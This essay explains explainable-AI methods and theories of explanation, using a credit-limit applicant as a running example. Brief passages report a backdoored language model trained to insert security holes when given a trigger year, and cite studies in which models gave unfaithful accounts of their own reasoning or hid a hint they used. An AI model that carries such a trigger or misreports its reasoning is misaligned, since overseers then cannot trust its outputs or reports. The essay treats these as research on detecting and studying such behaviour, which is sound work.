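# Purpose, audience and testable claims in explainable AI

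## What do explanation methods produce?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by fitting the function to past examples. Most models now in use contain too many of these numbers for anyone to tell from reading them why a given input leads to a given output. An explanation method takes such a model, and often a particular input, and returns something simpler, such as a list of scores, a picture, a sentence or a few past cases.

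Part of the demand for explanations comes from law. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan (*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning*, 2020). In 2016, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency launched a research funding programme called XAI. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) called for formal definitions and evidence in a field that still judged its results by "you'll know it when you see it".

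Lending also provides a useful example. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a small neural network on records of applications for home-equity credit. They kept the six most informative of the data's 23 features, and the network gets 73% of cases right. To make the setting familiar to participants, they presented the network as a model that scores requests for a higher credit card limit, where a higher score means approval is more likely. One applicant, whom they call Alex, has a score of 31. Alex might want to know why the score is 31 and what would raise it to 50.

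### Scores for features

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its importance to an output. For Alex, it would be a bar chart with six bars, one for each feature, such as his on-time payment rate or number of loans. The bars point one way for features that raised his score and the other way for features that lowered it. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute the numbers, and three are especially common.

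*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. It then fits a much simpler model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they describe the model's behaviour only for inputs close to Alex's. Because the copies are altered at random, a second run on the same applicant can return different weights. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes this weakness in LIME, which financial firms use widely.

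SHAP starts from the model's average output and adds Alex's features one at a time, recording how much the expected score changes at each step. The order of the steps affects the result, so the method averages over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, designed it so that the contributions add up exactly to the difference between Alex's score and the average. If the average score were 55 (an invented figure), Alex's six contributions would sum to minus 24. The calculation comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare it to dividing a company's profit among its employees, where each employee's share is the average difference their presence makes to the profit, taken over every possible group of colleagues.

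The oldest of the three uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input changed by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it for every pixel of a photograph and plotted the sizes as an image, which is the origin of the familiar heatmap. On Alex's record, the same calculation would return six sensitivities. A sensitivity differs from a contribution. The score may react strongly to the on-time payment rate even though Alex's own rate is average and so does little to explain why he scores below other applicants.

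Xuan and colleagues also showed their participants the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which is related to the gradient but more detailed. It plots the score that the model would give Alex as one feature varies across a range of values and the other five stay fixed.

### Changes and cases

A counterfactual explanation gives a smallest change to the input that would change the model's output, without describing how the model works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* for people subject to automated decisions. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have granted the loan at £45,000. A program can find such a change by searching outwards from the applicant's own values until it reaches values that the model scores differently. Alex would receive a short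 list of changes that together would bring the score to 50.

There is usually more than one such list. A somewhat higher payment rate might be enough, and so might fewer loans. Which change counts as "smallest" depends on how one measures distance between features in different units. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several varied counterfactuals, since the nearest one may involve something the applicant cannot change. They also point out that a counterfactual describes only how the model's output depends on its inputs. Producing one requires no knowledge of what causes people to repay their debts.

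Example-based explanations return whole cases. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a loan officer who checks a model's recommendation to approve an applicant by looking at similar people the bank approved before. For Alex, the officer would see a few past applicants with records like his and would have to work out what they have in common. Somebody also has to decide how many cases make a fair sample. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a credit application in which the researchers chose two typical customers to represent the data, but the domain experts wanted three or four.

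### One decision, or the whole model

All of these outputs concern a single score, so they are local explanations. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. For example, if a bank's model multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results, the weight on income would be a global fact about the model, while that weight times Alex's income would be income's local contribution to his score.

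A neural network has no such weights to read off, so a global explanation requires another method. One is to train a surrogate, a simpler model that learns to reproduce the network's outputs. Arya and colleagues recommend this for a bank executive who cares less about any one applicant than about whether the model generally relies on sensible factors. Ribeiro and colleagues instead select representative inputs and present the local explanations for them. This method needs some care because a local explanation does not by itself generalise. All nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed assumed that the trends in Alex's ICE curves would hold for other applicants, but the curves do not support that assumption.

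Everything described so far, including the surrogate, is also a post-hoc explanation, computed after training for a model that wasn't built to be readable. The alternative is to build a readable model from the start. As Lundberg and Lee put it, "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Credit scoring has long used such models, and *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) lists current versions: short decision trees, lists of if-then rules, and scoring systems that assign a few whole-number points per feature and add them up. With a points card, Alex could recompute the score by hand.

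Choosing a readable model can mean losing some accuracy, though in lending the loss looks moderate. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reports that, on credit data, large collections of decision trees beat a plain regression formula by a margin that is "material but not overwhelming". A simple form does not guarantee readability. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that no reader can follow a weighted sum over hundreds of features, even when every weight is shown. The larger obstacle is that some kinds of model have no readable alternative. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, prefer readable models where feasible, but say that no one knows how to build a large language model that way.

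Researchers use the terms for this distinction inconsistently. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, criticize the "interchangeable misuse" of "interpretability" and "explainability". They define interpretability as a passive property of a model that makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as the active steps someone takes to clarify a model. Arya and colleagues, in the same year, said in a footnote that they used the two terms more or less interchangeably. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) finds papers with "explainability" in the title that are about interpretability, and the reverse, and acknowledges that even specialists struggle to follow the literature. Below, "explainability" means post-hoc explanation, and "readable" describes a model built for direct inspection. "Interpretability" appears only in titles,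 quotations and the established name of the field of mechanistic interpretability.

### Inside a language model

That field developed around networks whose inputs are not six labelled columns. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text one fragment at a time. A feature attribution can still score each word of the prompt, but much recent work looks at the model's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They call an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and intervenes on them to support claims about cause and effect.

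Suppose the bank gives such a model Alex's file and a covering letter, and asks for a recommendation. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to detect a property from the larger model's activations. The researcher might gather activations from thousands of letters, label each letter by whether the writer mentions losing a job, and train the probe to predict the label. Probes can be very accurate. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that its developers had deliberately trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Simple probes detected almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was active. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but it takes an intervention to determine whether the model uses that information in forming its recommendation.

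A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a few active features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature will be easy to interpret. The individual units of a language model are hard to label directly because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. No one specifies the SAE's features in advance, and SAEs have extracted millions of them from a single model. For Alex's letter, the output would be a short list of active features, one of which might be labelled "job loss". A person or another language model assigns each label afterwards by looking at the texts on which the feature is active, and the label can be wrong.

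A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers say carries out a given behaviour. To find one, they switch components off, or replace their activations with those from a different input, and check whether the behaviour changes. They then draw a diagram of the components and their connections, such as those that carry information about a late payment from the letter to the word "decline". Barez and colleagues caution that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker evidence than identifying the mechanism precisely. Their survey also covers training-data attribution, which estimates which training documents most influenced an output. This is the closest equivalent for a language model to the loan officer's similar applicants, and it mostly doesn't examine the model's internals.

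The remaining kind of explanation requires no extra tools, because the model writes it. Many language models produce a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before the final answer. The bank's model might write that Alex's income is steady but that two late payments outweigh it. This is the easiest to read of the explanations described here, and researchers rely on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% of them make a central claim that depends on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation.

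A model's explanation of its own reasoning is often unfaithful, meaning that it does not match what the model actually computes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* recounts a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. Part of the computation used features that act like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. In another experiment, researchers inserted an answer into the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models from early 2025, mentioned the hint in about 25% and 39% of cases respectively.

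Some evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning can be faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although the study tested only one type of hint on one set of questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that the written steps tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the task right. If so, a chain of thought deserves more trust on a long calculation than on a judgement the model could have reached without writing anything, and a loan recommendation may well be such a judgement.

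### What is missing from the output

Alex's bank could obtain six bars, a curve, a list of changes and some past customers, and from the language model it could obtain active features, a diagram and a paragraph of prose. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) object that the purpose of explanation methods often remains unclear, and that different attribution methods produce very different results for what sounds like a single question. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 conference papers and trace the limited practical use of such tools to a lack of explicit objectives and of claims that evidence could refute.

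A heatmap or a list of scores normally comes with no statement of whom it is for, what question it answers, or what result would show it to be wrong. The interviews about Alex suggest how readers interpret explanations without that information. None of the nine participants had formal training in machine learning, and all of them correctly read what the bar chart showed. But four then took a negative bar as a sign of which way to move that feature, and seven took the features named in the counterfactual to be the most important ones for the original score. Neither conclusion follows from the explanations they saw.

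## What makes something an explanation?

Some philosophers deny that bar charts and heatmaps are explanations at all, because they are nothing like the claims that make up an explanation in the philosophical sense, as Boge and Mosig (2025) report in *Put it to the Test*. Whether this objection is fair depends on what an explanation is, which philosophers of science have argued about since at least 1948. XAI authors often draw on three of their accounts. Naik and Turán (2020) point out in *Explanation from Specification* that AI researchers can borrow from philosophy without settling its disputes, since they need a useful idea more than an exact definition. However, a computer has to be able to produce the explanation.

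One refusal is enough to compare the accounts. Suppose the bank turns down every request that scores below 50, including Alex's, which scored 31. Why did it turn him down?

### Deriving the refusal from a law

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* lists their conditions: the premises must be true, the event must follow from them logically, and at least one premise must be a law of nature without which the deduction would be invalid. For example, Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's present position and velocity together entail where Mars will be next year. The deduction shows that the event was to be expected.

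Alex's refusal is easy to deduce. The network converts any six feature values into a score by a fixed formula, the formula gives 31 for Alex's values, and the bank refuses every score below 50. But it is doubtful whether the formula is a law. Hempel wanted to separate laws, such as that gases expand when heated under constant pressure, from accidental truths, such as that every member of a certain school board is bald. He never found a definition that satisfied him. The network's formula has no exceptions, but it describes one piece of software and no longer holds once the bank retrains the network.

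If the formula does count, a printout of all the network's weights, together with Alex's record, would be a complete explanation, although nobody could follow it. Hempel could have accepted this because, according to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024), he held that terms such as "understanding" lie outside the logic of explanation. People can read the bar chart, but it fails his conditions because it cites no general rule that connects features to scores.

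The account also lets in deductions that explain nothing. In a well-known counterexample, no man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and John Jones takes them, so it follows that he will not get pregnant, though the pills have nothing to do with it. Similarly, if the bank refuses every applicant who scores below 50 and has an x in their name, Alex's refusal follows from his score and his name, but the x is irrelevant. A deduction can also run in the wrong direction. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of its shadow. The height can also be deduced from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, an analyst could often work out Alex's payment rate from his score and his other five features, but the score does not explain how he pays his bills.

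Hempel added a version for statistical laws, in which the premises must make the event highly probable. Under this version, a 90% refusal rate among applicants with two late payments would explain why the bank refused one of them, but a 30% rate would not.

### Why this rather than that

For van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation has to begin with questions. In his example, a guest complains about the long shadow that a tower casts over the terrace. His host replies that he built the tower in 1930 and made it 175 feet high, one foot for each year since Marie Antoinette's birth, and that the shadow's length follows from geometry. A maid says instead that the host chose the height so that the shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love to a woman. If she is right, the shadow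 explains the tower's height. The direction of explanation, which seemed fixed in the flagpole case, depends on what the questioner wants to know.

Mattioli and colleagues write van Fraassen's why-question as a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the fact in question. X is the contrast class, the alternatives the questioner has in mind. R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. In the version Naik and Turán use, "because A" answers the question if A stands in the relation R to the topic and its alternatives, A is itself plausible, and the topic is more plausible than the alternatives in that context.

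Alex's question can mean different things. If he asks why the bank refused him rather than approved him, his payment rate may be the answer. If he asks why it refused him but approved his sister, who pays just as promptly, his payment rate can't be the answer, but his larger number of loans may be. People may also want different kinds of reasons. An engineer wants to know what in the record produced the score, while a regulator may want the bank to justify using payment history at all. On this account, a bar chart that isn't tied to a question explains nothing, even if its numbers are accurate.

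Van Fraassen also allows for questions that rest on a mistake. If Alex asks whether his age or his postcode counted against him, and the network receives neither, the proper response is to deny what the question presupposes, which van Fraassen calls a correction. Feature attribution methods cannot give one, because they return the same six numbers whatever Alex believed when he asked.

### What would happen under intervention

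James Woodward's 2003 account ties explanation to the results of interventions. An intervention is an idealised experiment that changes one factor without affecting the outcome by any other route. As Mattioli and colleagues summarise the account, C causes E only if intervening on C would change E while the relationship between the two stayed the same. Correlation alone, the lowest rung of the "causal ladder", is not enough. Someone who has an explanation in this sense can say what would have happened if things had been different.

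This is unusually easy to check with a model. The bank can raise the payment rate in Alex's record, keep the other five features fixed and run the network again. If the score rises, the payment rate belongs in the explanation. Removing the x from his name changes nothing, and typing a new score on the screen does not change how he has paid his bills, so neither of the troublesome deductions counts as an explanation. The ICE curve and the counterfactual explanation do count, because each reports the results of changing the model's inputs. A SHAP contribution is harder to classify, because it is an average over many combinations of features and not the effect of any single change. Some of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed nevertheless read it as one.

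Intervening on Alex's record is different from changing how he behaves. If he paid more promptly for a year, his other features might change too, and his new score could differ from the one the bank got by editing a single field.

Woodward's account gives the audience a smaller role than van Fraassen's does. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) observes that Woodward and his followers motivate their view by the usefulness of causal information but leave such practical factors out when they develop it. For Woodward, context only fixes the contrast class. Once Alex has made clear that he means "rather than approved", the facts about interventions determine the explanation, whoever is asking.

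### Correct answers and good answers

Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, sorts theories of explanation by whether they consider the audience. Non-pragmatic theories define an explanation as the correct answer to a why-question, while pragmatic theories define it as a good answer for someone to give to a particular audience. Hempel's account is non-pragmatic, van Fraassen's is pragmatic, and Woodward's is mostly non-pragmatic, with a concession to context.

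Kim illustrates the difference with a young boy who asks a medical researcher why his brother has Down's syndrome. The researcher hands him a scientific paper on chromosome 21. On a non-pragmatic theory, the boy has received an explanation but failed to understand it, whereas on a pragmatic theory he has not received a good one.

Suppose a network classifies a microscope image of tissue as cancerous, and a heatmap correctly marks the pixels that led to that classification. The patient sees coloured blotches. A non-pragmatic theorist can say that the map is correct and that the patient lacks the training to read it. A pragmatic theorist would call it a poor explanation for the patient and perhaps a good one for a pathologist, who recognises the marked cells.

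A map can also fail someone who has the training to read it. An engineer might suspect that the network responds to brightness rather than cancer. If the cancerous cells in this image are also the brightest, the map marks the same pixels on either hypothesis, so it cannot help the engineer decide between them. The map correctly shows where the relevant pixels are, but the engineer asked which property of those pixels matters. A non-pragmatic theorist can also accept this diagnosis, because a correct answer presupposes a question. The two camps are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, though they still disagree about whether an answer to the right question must also be one that its recipient can follow.

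Kim thinks that an explanation in XAI must be understandable to the people it is for. The practical, legal and ethical demands for explanation come from people who want to understand decisions, and an explanation they cannot understand does not meet those demands. Making explanations understandable means tolerating some inaccuracy. For example, a drawing that shows humans descending from present-day apes may help a small child grasp evolution, even though the two share a common ancestor.

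### Is a good explanation whatever satisfies the listener?

Kim worries that if an explanation is good when it serves its audience's goals, and the goal is for oncologists to trust a diagnostic system, then hypnotising them would be a good explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises a similar concern about research on the internals of language models. It grants that a circuit can be valuable if it lets researchers steer a model reliably, even when nobody can prove that the circuit matches the model's true computation. But it warns that pragmatism without discipline can become "an excuse for vagueness", with researchers claiming success on easy substitutes for the question that matters.

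A related weakness of van Fraassen's theory is that it puts no limit on what may count as relevant. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon concluded in 1987 that, on this theory, almost anything can explain almost anything. Their example was the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year. If the questioner's relevance relation is astral influence, a true description of the planets' positions seems to qualify as an answer.

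Van Fraassen's text already contains part of a reply. He separates working out which question someone is asking from evaluating the answers, and he evaluates them against the science accepted in that context. According to accepted science, the planets have no bearing on the date of an assassination. This helps less in a community of astrologers, and a bank can have a similar problem, since its accepted background theory may include mistaken beliefs about who repays loans. A different reply is that an explanation can be relative to a question without being subjective. Alex chooses whether to compare himself with his sister, but his choice does not affect which differences between their records moved the score.

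Kim's own reply is a test with three conditions. First, the audience must be able to answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different, a condition based on Woodward's idea. Second, the explanation must be reasonably accurate, which rules out hypnosis. Third, the audience must not get the answers right by luck, so the examiner should ask several varied questions.

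His main example is an invented mortgage dispute. A black applicant rejected by a bank's AI suspects discrimination. The bank submits ten equally qualified fake applications, and the AI accepts all five from white applicants and two of the five from black applicants. After further investigation, the bank explains that the AI had linked African American names to poor postcodes, and poor postcodes to lower repayment. On Kim's test, the explanation is good only if the applicant can confidently say that a whiter-sounding name would have made approval more likely.

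The test makes "understands" measurable, and a regulator could set a pass mark. But most of the protection against false explanations comes from the accuracy condition, and Kim says little about how to check it. The ten applications would not be enough, because if the three rejections had fallen at random, all three would have gone to black applicants one time in twelve. An applicant could pass the examination with an explanation that was wrong about the AI, as long as the examiner believed it too. A pragmatic theory therefore still needs an independent way to check whether an explanation is true.

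### Testing what the output suggests

Boge and Mosig propose holding XAI explanations to the standards of science. Their descriptive thesis is that XAI outputs can help scientists understand the world if those outputs are part of a wider research process. Their normative thesis is that, for this to work, scientists must make the resulting explanations testable.

The argument for the descriptive thesis starts from the premise that explanations are valuable because they help people act more effectively. For example, the British navy gave its sailors lemons against scurvy from 1797, but for more than a century the remedy kept failing and nobody understood why. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper had weakened it. The identification of vitamin C in 1933 explained the failures and led to a cheap synthetic version.

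Their next premise is that accurate prediction alone does not provide such an explanation. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 known structures but does not provide a mechanism by which proteins fold. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that when a model fails to provide understanding, the reason is a lack of evidence connecting it to the phenomenon, not its opacity. Boge and Mosig reply that AlphaFold2 has plenty of such evidence but still does not explain why proteins fold as they do.

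Boge and Mosig then argue that researchers can discover what a model has learned without discovering how it works. Particle physicists gave a network extra quantities calculated from physical laws, and its performance hardly improved. When physicists removed that information from the data, performance collapsed. The network had evidently been extracting the information from the data already, although the experiments did not reveal how. They conclude that XAI has a narrow sense, explaining the model, and a broad sense, which includes finding the patterns the model uses and their causes in the world. Scientists can combine such a pattern with what they already know to form a hypothesis. Because the XAI output only helps them reach an explanation, Boge and Mosig can largely agree with the philosophers who deny that the output is itself an explanation.

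The normative thesis rests on a principle from the philosopher Heather Douglas, that a scientific explanation must make testable predictions available. Without them, researchers can always invent a plausible story, as some evolutionary biologists have done by finding a use for every trait of an organism. XAI outputs invite stories of this kind because several hypotheses usually fit the same output. Boge and Mosig therefore look for evidence that one hypothesis predicts and its rival rules out. They use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E, given everything known before:

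power(E, H) = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

Explanatory power runs from −1, when H perfectly explains the absence of E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E. In the tissue image example, with invented figures, let H be the hypothesis that the heatmap marks cancer and H′ the rival that it marks bright pixels. Suppose that exactly one is true and that both are equally likely at the start. Let E be the result that a chemical stain showing cancerous regions agrees with the heatmap, which has probability 0.95 under H and 0.05 under H′. If the stain agrees, the probability of H rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The explanatory power of H is 0.9 and that of H′ is −0.9. But if cancerous cells are usually bright as well, so that agreement has probability 0.8 under H′, the same result raises the probability of H only to 0.54.

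The remaining premise is that the evidence should come from outside the data on which researchers trained and tested the model, since those data may be peculiar in a way that misleads everyone. (Comparisons with null models, such as networks with random weights, are a separate kind of test.)

### Two attempts in the life sciences

In an experiment of this kind in 2022, Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to distinguish images of tissue with tumours from images without, then mapped the pixels that mattered most to its classifications. The map suggested that the network had learned to locate cancerous cells. They checked this against a second experiment, in which two standard laboratory dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, revealed the tumour regions, and the results were consistent with the hypothesis. The explanation method had thus yielded a claim that a laboratory experiment could have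 refuted. However, as Boge and Mosig concede, the claim was about why the model classified images as it did, and the work produced no new knowledge about cancer.

They think a study in pharmacology by Feldmann and colleagues (2021) comes closer. Some compounds act on one protein in the body and others on two, and chemists want to know which structural features make the difference. In an earlier study, classifiers trained to tell the two kinds apart for one pair of proteins typically did no better than guessing on another pair, so any such features seemed to be specific to a pair. Feldmann and colleagues trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) and used Shapley values, the quantity behind SHAP, to find the atoms and bonds that most often led to a "dual-target" prediction. In some compounds, the highlighted parts formed a caffeine molecule. The models also misclassified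 almost all of the few single-target compounds that contained caffeine, which is further evidence that they relied on it.

The resulting chemical hypothesis was that a caffeine component causes dual-target behaviour in a certain class of compounds. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study of different caffeine-based molecules that act on the same two proteins, monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Boge and Mosig conclude from this that the only reasonable explanation is that caffeine is connected to the behaviour.

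That seems too strong. The 2008 study is independent of the models' data, but it was already in print, and a literature search is a weaker test than an experiment that could have failed. The misclassified compounds also pose a problem for the causal claim. They contain caffeine but count as single-target, so either caffeine is not sufficient or nobody had noticed their second target. Boge and Mosig describe better tests, such as altering the caffeine component or comparing many varied compounds with and without it. The case shows that an XAI output can lead to a testable hypothesis about the world, which is what the descriptive thesis needs, but it is weaker evidence that the hypothesis is true.

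### A theory of the classifier

Another proposal is to build a single scientific theory of the model itself. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* that XAI methods produce isolated answers, which can contradict one another even about the same model. They would maintain one theory for as long as the model is in use, and derive explanations from it for developers, operators and auditors.

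Müller and colleagues base their approach on van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory must fit everything observed but need not be true about what nobody can observe. For them, a theory of a classifier consists of a record of observed inputs and outputs, a readable surrogate that reproduces all of them, a specification of the form surrogates may take, a procedure for building and repairing the surrogate, and documentation that lets outsiders audit the whole. When a new case contradicts the surrogate, the maintainers must update it. They do not claim to have found the model's true reasoning.

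In an earlier paper, *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. Their algorithm went through 1,671 cases and built a set of rules. Each rule gives ranges for a few measurements and the class the network assigns within them. The algorithm used a feature attribution method to choose the measurements for each case. With LIME and at most four measurements per rule, it produced 13 rules, which matched the network on 98% of 626 new cases. With a different attribution method and at most two measurements per rule, it produced 72 rules, which matched on 87%. Both sets fit all the earlier observations, so the observations alone did not determine the theory.

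Fitting the record is a weak requirement by itself, because a list of past cases would meet it. The earlier paper also required good performance on new cases. The 2026 version drops that requirement and relies on prompt updates and practical virtues such as compactness. The appeal to van Fraassen is also a little strained, because his modesty concerns things nobody can observe. Anyone with access to a network can read every weight and activation, even if they cannot yet make sense of them, so the appeal suits an outside auditor better than the bank's own engineers.

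A larger objection is that a theory can describe the model accurately and still be wrong about the world. The abalone network is right about 64% of the time. Rules that match its predictions in 98% of cases describe the network very well, but they also reproduce most of its mistakes about abalone, so a marine biologist who took them for facts about shellfish would often be wrong.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The biologist wants to understand abalone and uses the network only as a tool. Alex wants to know why the bank refused him. The network's score led to the refusal, even if it is a poor guide to whether he would repay, so a correct theory of the network is also a theory of the part of the world he is asking about.

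## Who is an explanation for, and what should it let them do?

Alex and the marine biologist need different things from an explanation, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues build such differences into their definition of explainability. They begin with the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand. Which details help, and whether the result is clear, depend on the listener. Under their definition, an AI is therefore explainable to a particular audience only if it gives details or reasons that let that audience follow how it works. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, may meet this definition for a statistician without any additions, while a bank customer may need a chart of it first.

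Barredo Arrieta and colleagues criticise a simpler definition for leaving out purpose, but their own covers the audience and only implies a purpose. Their survey lists nine goals and the audiences that mainly pursue each. Fairness, for example, matters mostly to regulators and to people affected by a model's decisions, while data scientists want to know whether they can reuse a model on another problem. But one person can have several goals. Alex might want to overturn the refusal, or he might accept it and want to qualify next year.

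### Topic, stakeholder and goal

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, separates the audience from the purpose. He describes XAI as providing instruments (explanation methods) that explain a topic to a stakeholder in order to achieve a goal. The stakeholder is a member of the audience, and the topic is the aspect of the model that needs explaining, such as how its outputs depend on its inputs or what happens inside it.

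Topic and stakeholder together define what Buchholz calls an epistemic end, a change in what somebody believes or understands. The instrument is a means to that end, and the explanation can then be a means to a further goal, which may have nothing to do with knowledge. Someone choosing an instrument therefore works backwards from the goal to the understanding that would achieve it, and then to an instrument that would produce that understanding. They ought to adopt an instrument if and only if it furthers the epistemic end. Several instruments may qualify, but the more precisely someone specifies the end, the fewer do.

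Buchholz compares two systems that give users explanations in similar-looking sentences. One classifies photographs of birds and might report that a bird is a Western Grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye. The other explains a self-driving car's actions and might report that the car is driving forward because there are no other cars in its lane. The bird sentence describes visible features that distinguish the species, while the car sentence draws on what the controlling network attends to internally. A user who wanted to know how the bird classifier works inside would learn very little from its sentence.

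Buchholz discusses loan applicants but no regulators. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, cover both ends of the range. They imagine a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the system interpreted its inputs, and the owner wants to know that it was trying to save a life. A court wants to know which rules produced the decision and who is responsible for the damage. For Alex's bank, one could fill in Buchholz's three variables like this:

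| Stakeholder (s) | Topic (t) | Goal (g) | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where the network makes mistakes, across many applicants | Repair it | Error rates for different kinds of applicant, with attributions for the failures |
| Loan officer | Why Alex scores 31 when similar applicants score higher | Decide whether to follow the recommendation | Similar past cases, and curves for single features |
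| Alex, contesting | Whether the score rests on a mistake or an improper factor | Overturn the refusal | Counterfactuals that may involve any feature |
| Alex, reapplying | What he could do to reach 50 | Get approved | Counterfactuals limited to things he can change |
| Regulator | How the bank's decisions, human and automated, differ between groups | Decide whether the bank broke the law | Comparisons of outcomes, and a record of who decided what |

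No single explanation could serve all of these audiences. The list of changes that would bring Alex's score to 50 contains nothing about other applicants, so a regulator cannot use it to check whether the bank treats groups differently, and a developer cannot use it to find where the network goes wrong. A comparison of refusal rates would help the regulator but would not explain Alex's score to him. The bank could put everything into one document, but that document would still contain several explanations, and Alex would have to work out which one was meant for him.

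A counterfactual for contesting a decision may need to include a feature that a counterfactual for reapplying should leave out. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, use the example of age. Nobody can become younger, so a counterfactual for reapplying should leave age out, but an applicant who suspects age discrimination needs one that includes it. Buchholz, following earlier critics, concludes that ordinary counterfactuals suit contesting but not reapplying, because changing one's behaviour can have different results from editing a record.

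Buchholz offers no way to find out whether a method serves its goal, which would take evidence about real readers. He also takes the goal as given, so if a bank's goal were to receive fewer complaints, his rule would favour whichever explanation discouraged them.

### Two cultures of explanation

The position paper *Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) reduces the many audiences to two. RED XAI, an abbreviation for research on data, exploring models and debugging them, serves developers and researchers, mostly during training. Its explanations should be faithful even if they are complicated. BLUE XAI, which covers responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics, serves customers and patients, mostly once the model is in use. Its explanations should be simple. The colours also allude to computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and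 a blue team defends it.

Biecek and Samek think the field neglects RED XAI. Most of the highly cited recent surveys they examined concentrate on BLUE themes such as trust and fairness. They also complain that reviewers often demand studies with a wide range of users, even for methods that only developers will see, which makes advanced debugging tools harder to publish. Buchholz's account supports this complaint, because a study of other stakeholders is weak evidence about the ones a method is meant for.

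Biecek and Samek say that BLUE XAI can also help a citizen challenge a decision, so the two colours do not simply divide questioning a model from reassuring its users. Alex belongs to the BLUE audience, but if he contests the refusal, his purpose is to question the model. The division therefore merges audience and purpose again. Biecek and Samek accept that some applications will not fit, and they prefer two categories because people can remember them. Two categories may be enough for deciding what research to encourage, but a bank deciding what to send Alex also needs to know his goal.

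### Choosing what to say

Even when the topic, stakeholder and goal are clear, an explainer can usually say many true things. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* models the choice among them mathematically. It is a general theory of how people explain things to one another and does not discuss XAI, but its parts correspond closely to Buchholz's.

A listener has asked why something happened. He considers several causal situations possible and gives each a probability. He also faces a decision problem, which consists of a set of actions and a reward for each action in each situation. When the speaker answers "because X", he rules out every situation in which X was not a cause and rescales the remaining probabilities. He then chooses an action, favouring those with a higher expected reward:

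probability of choosing action a is proportional to exp(β × expected reward of a)

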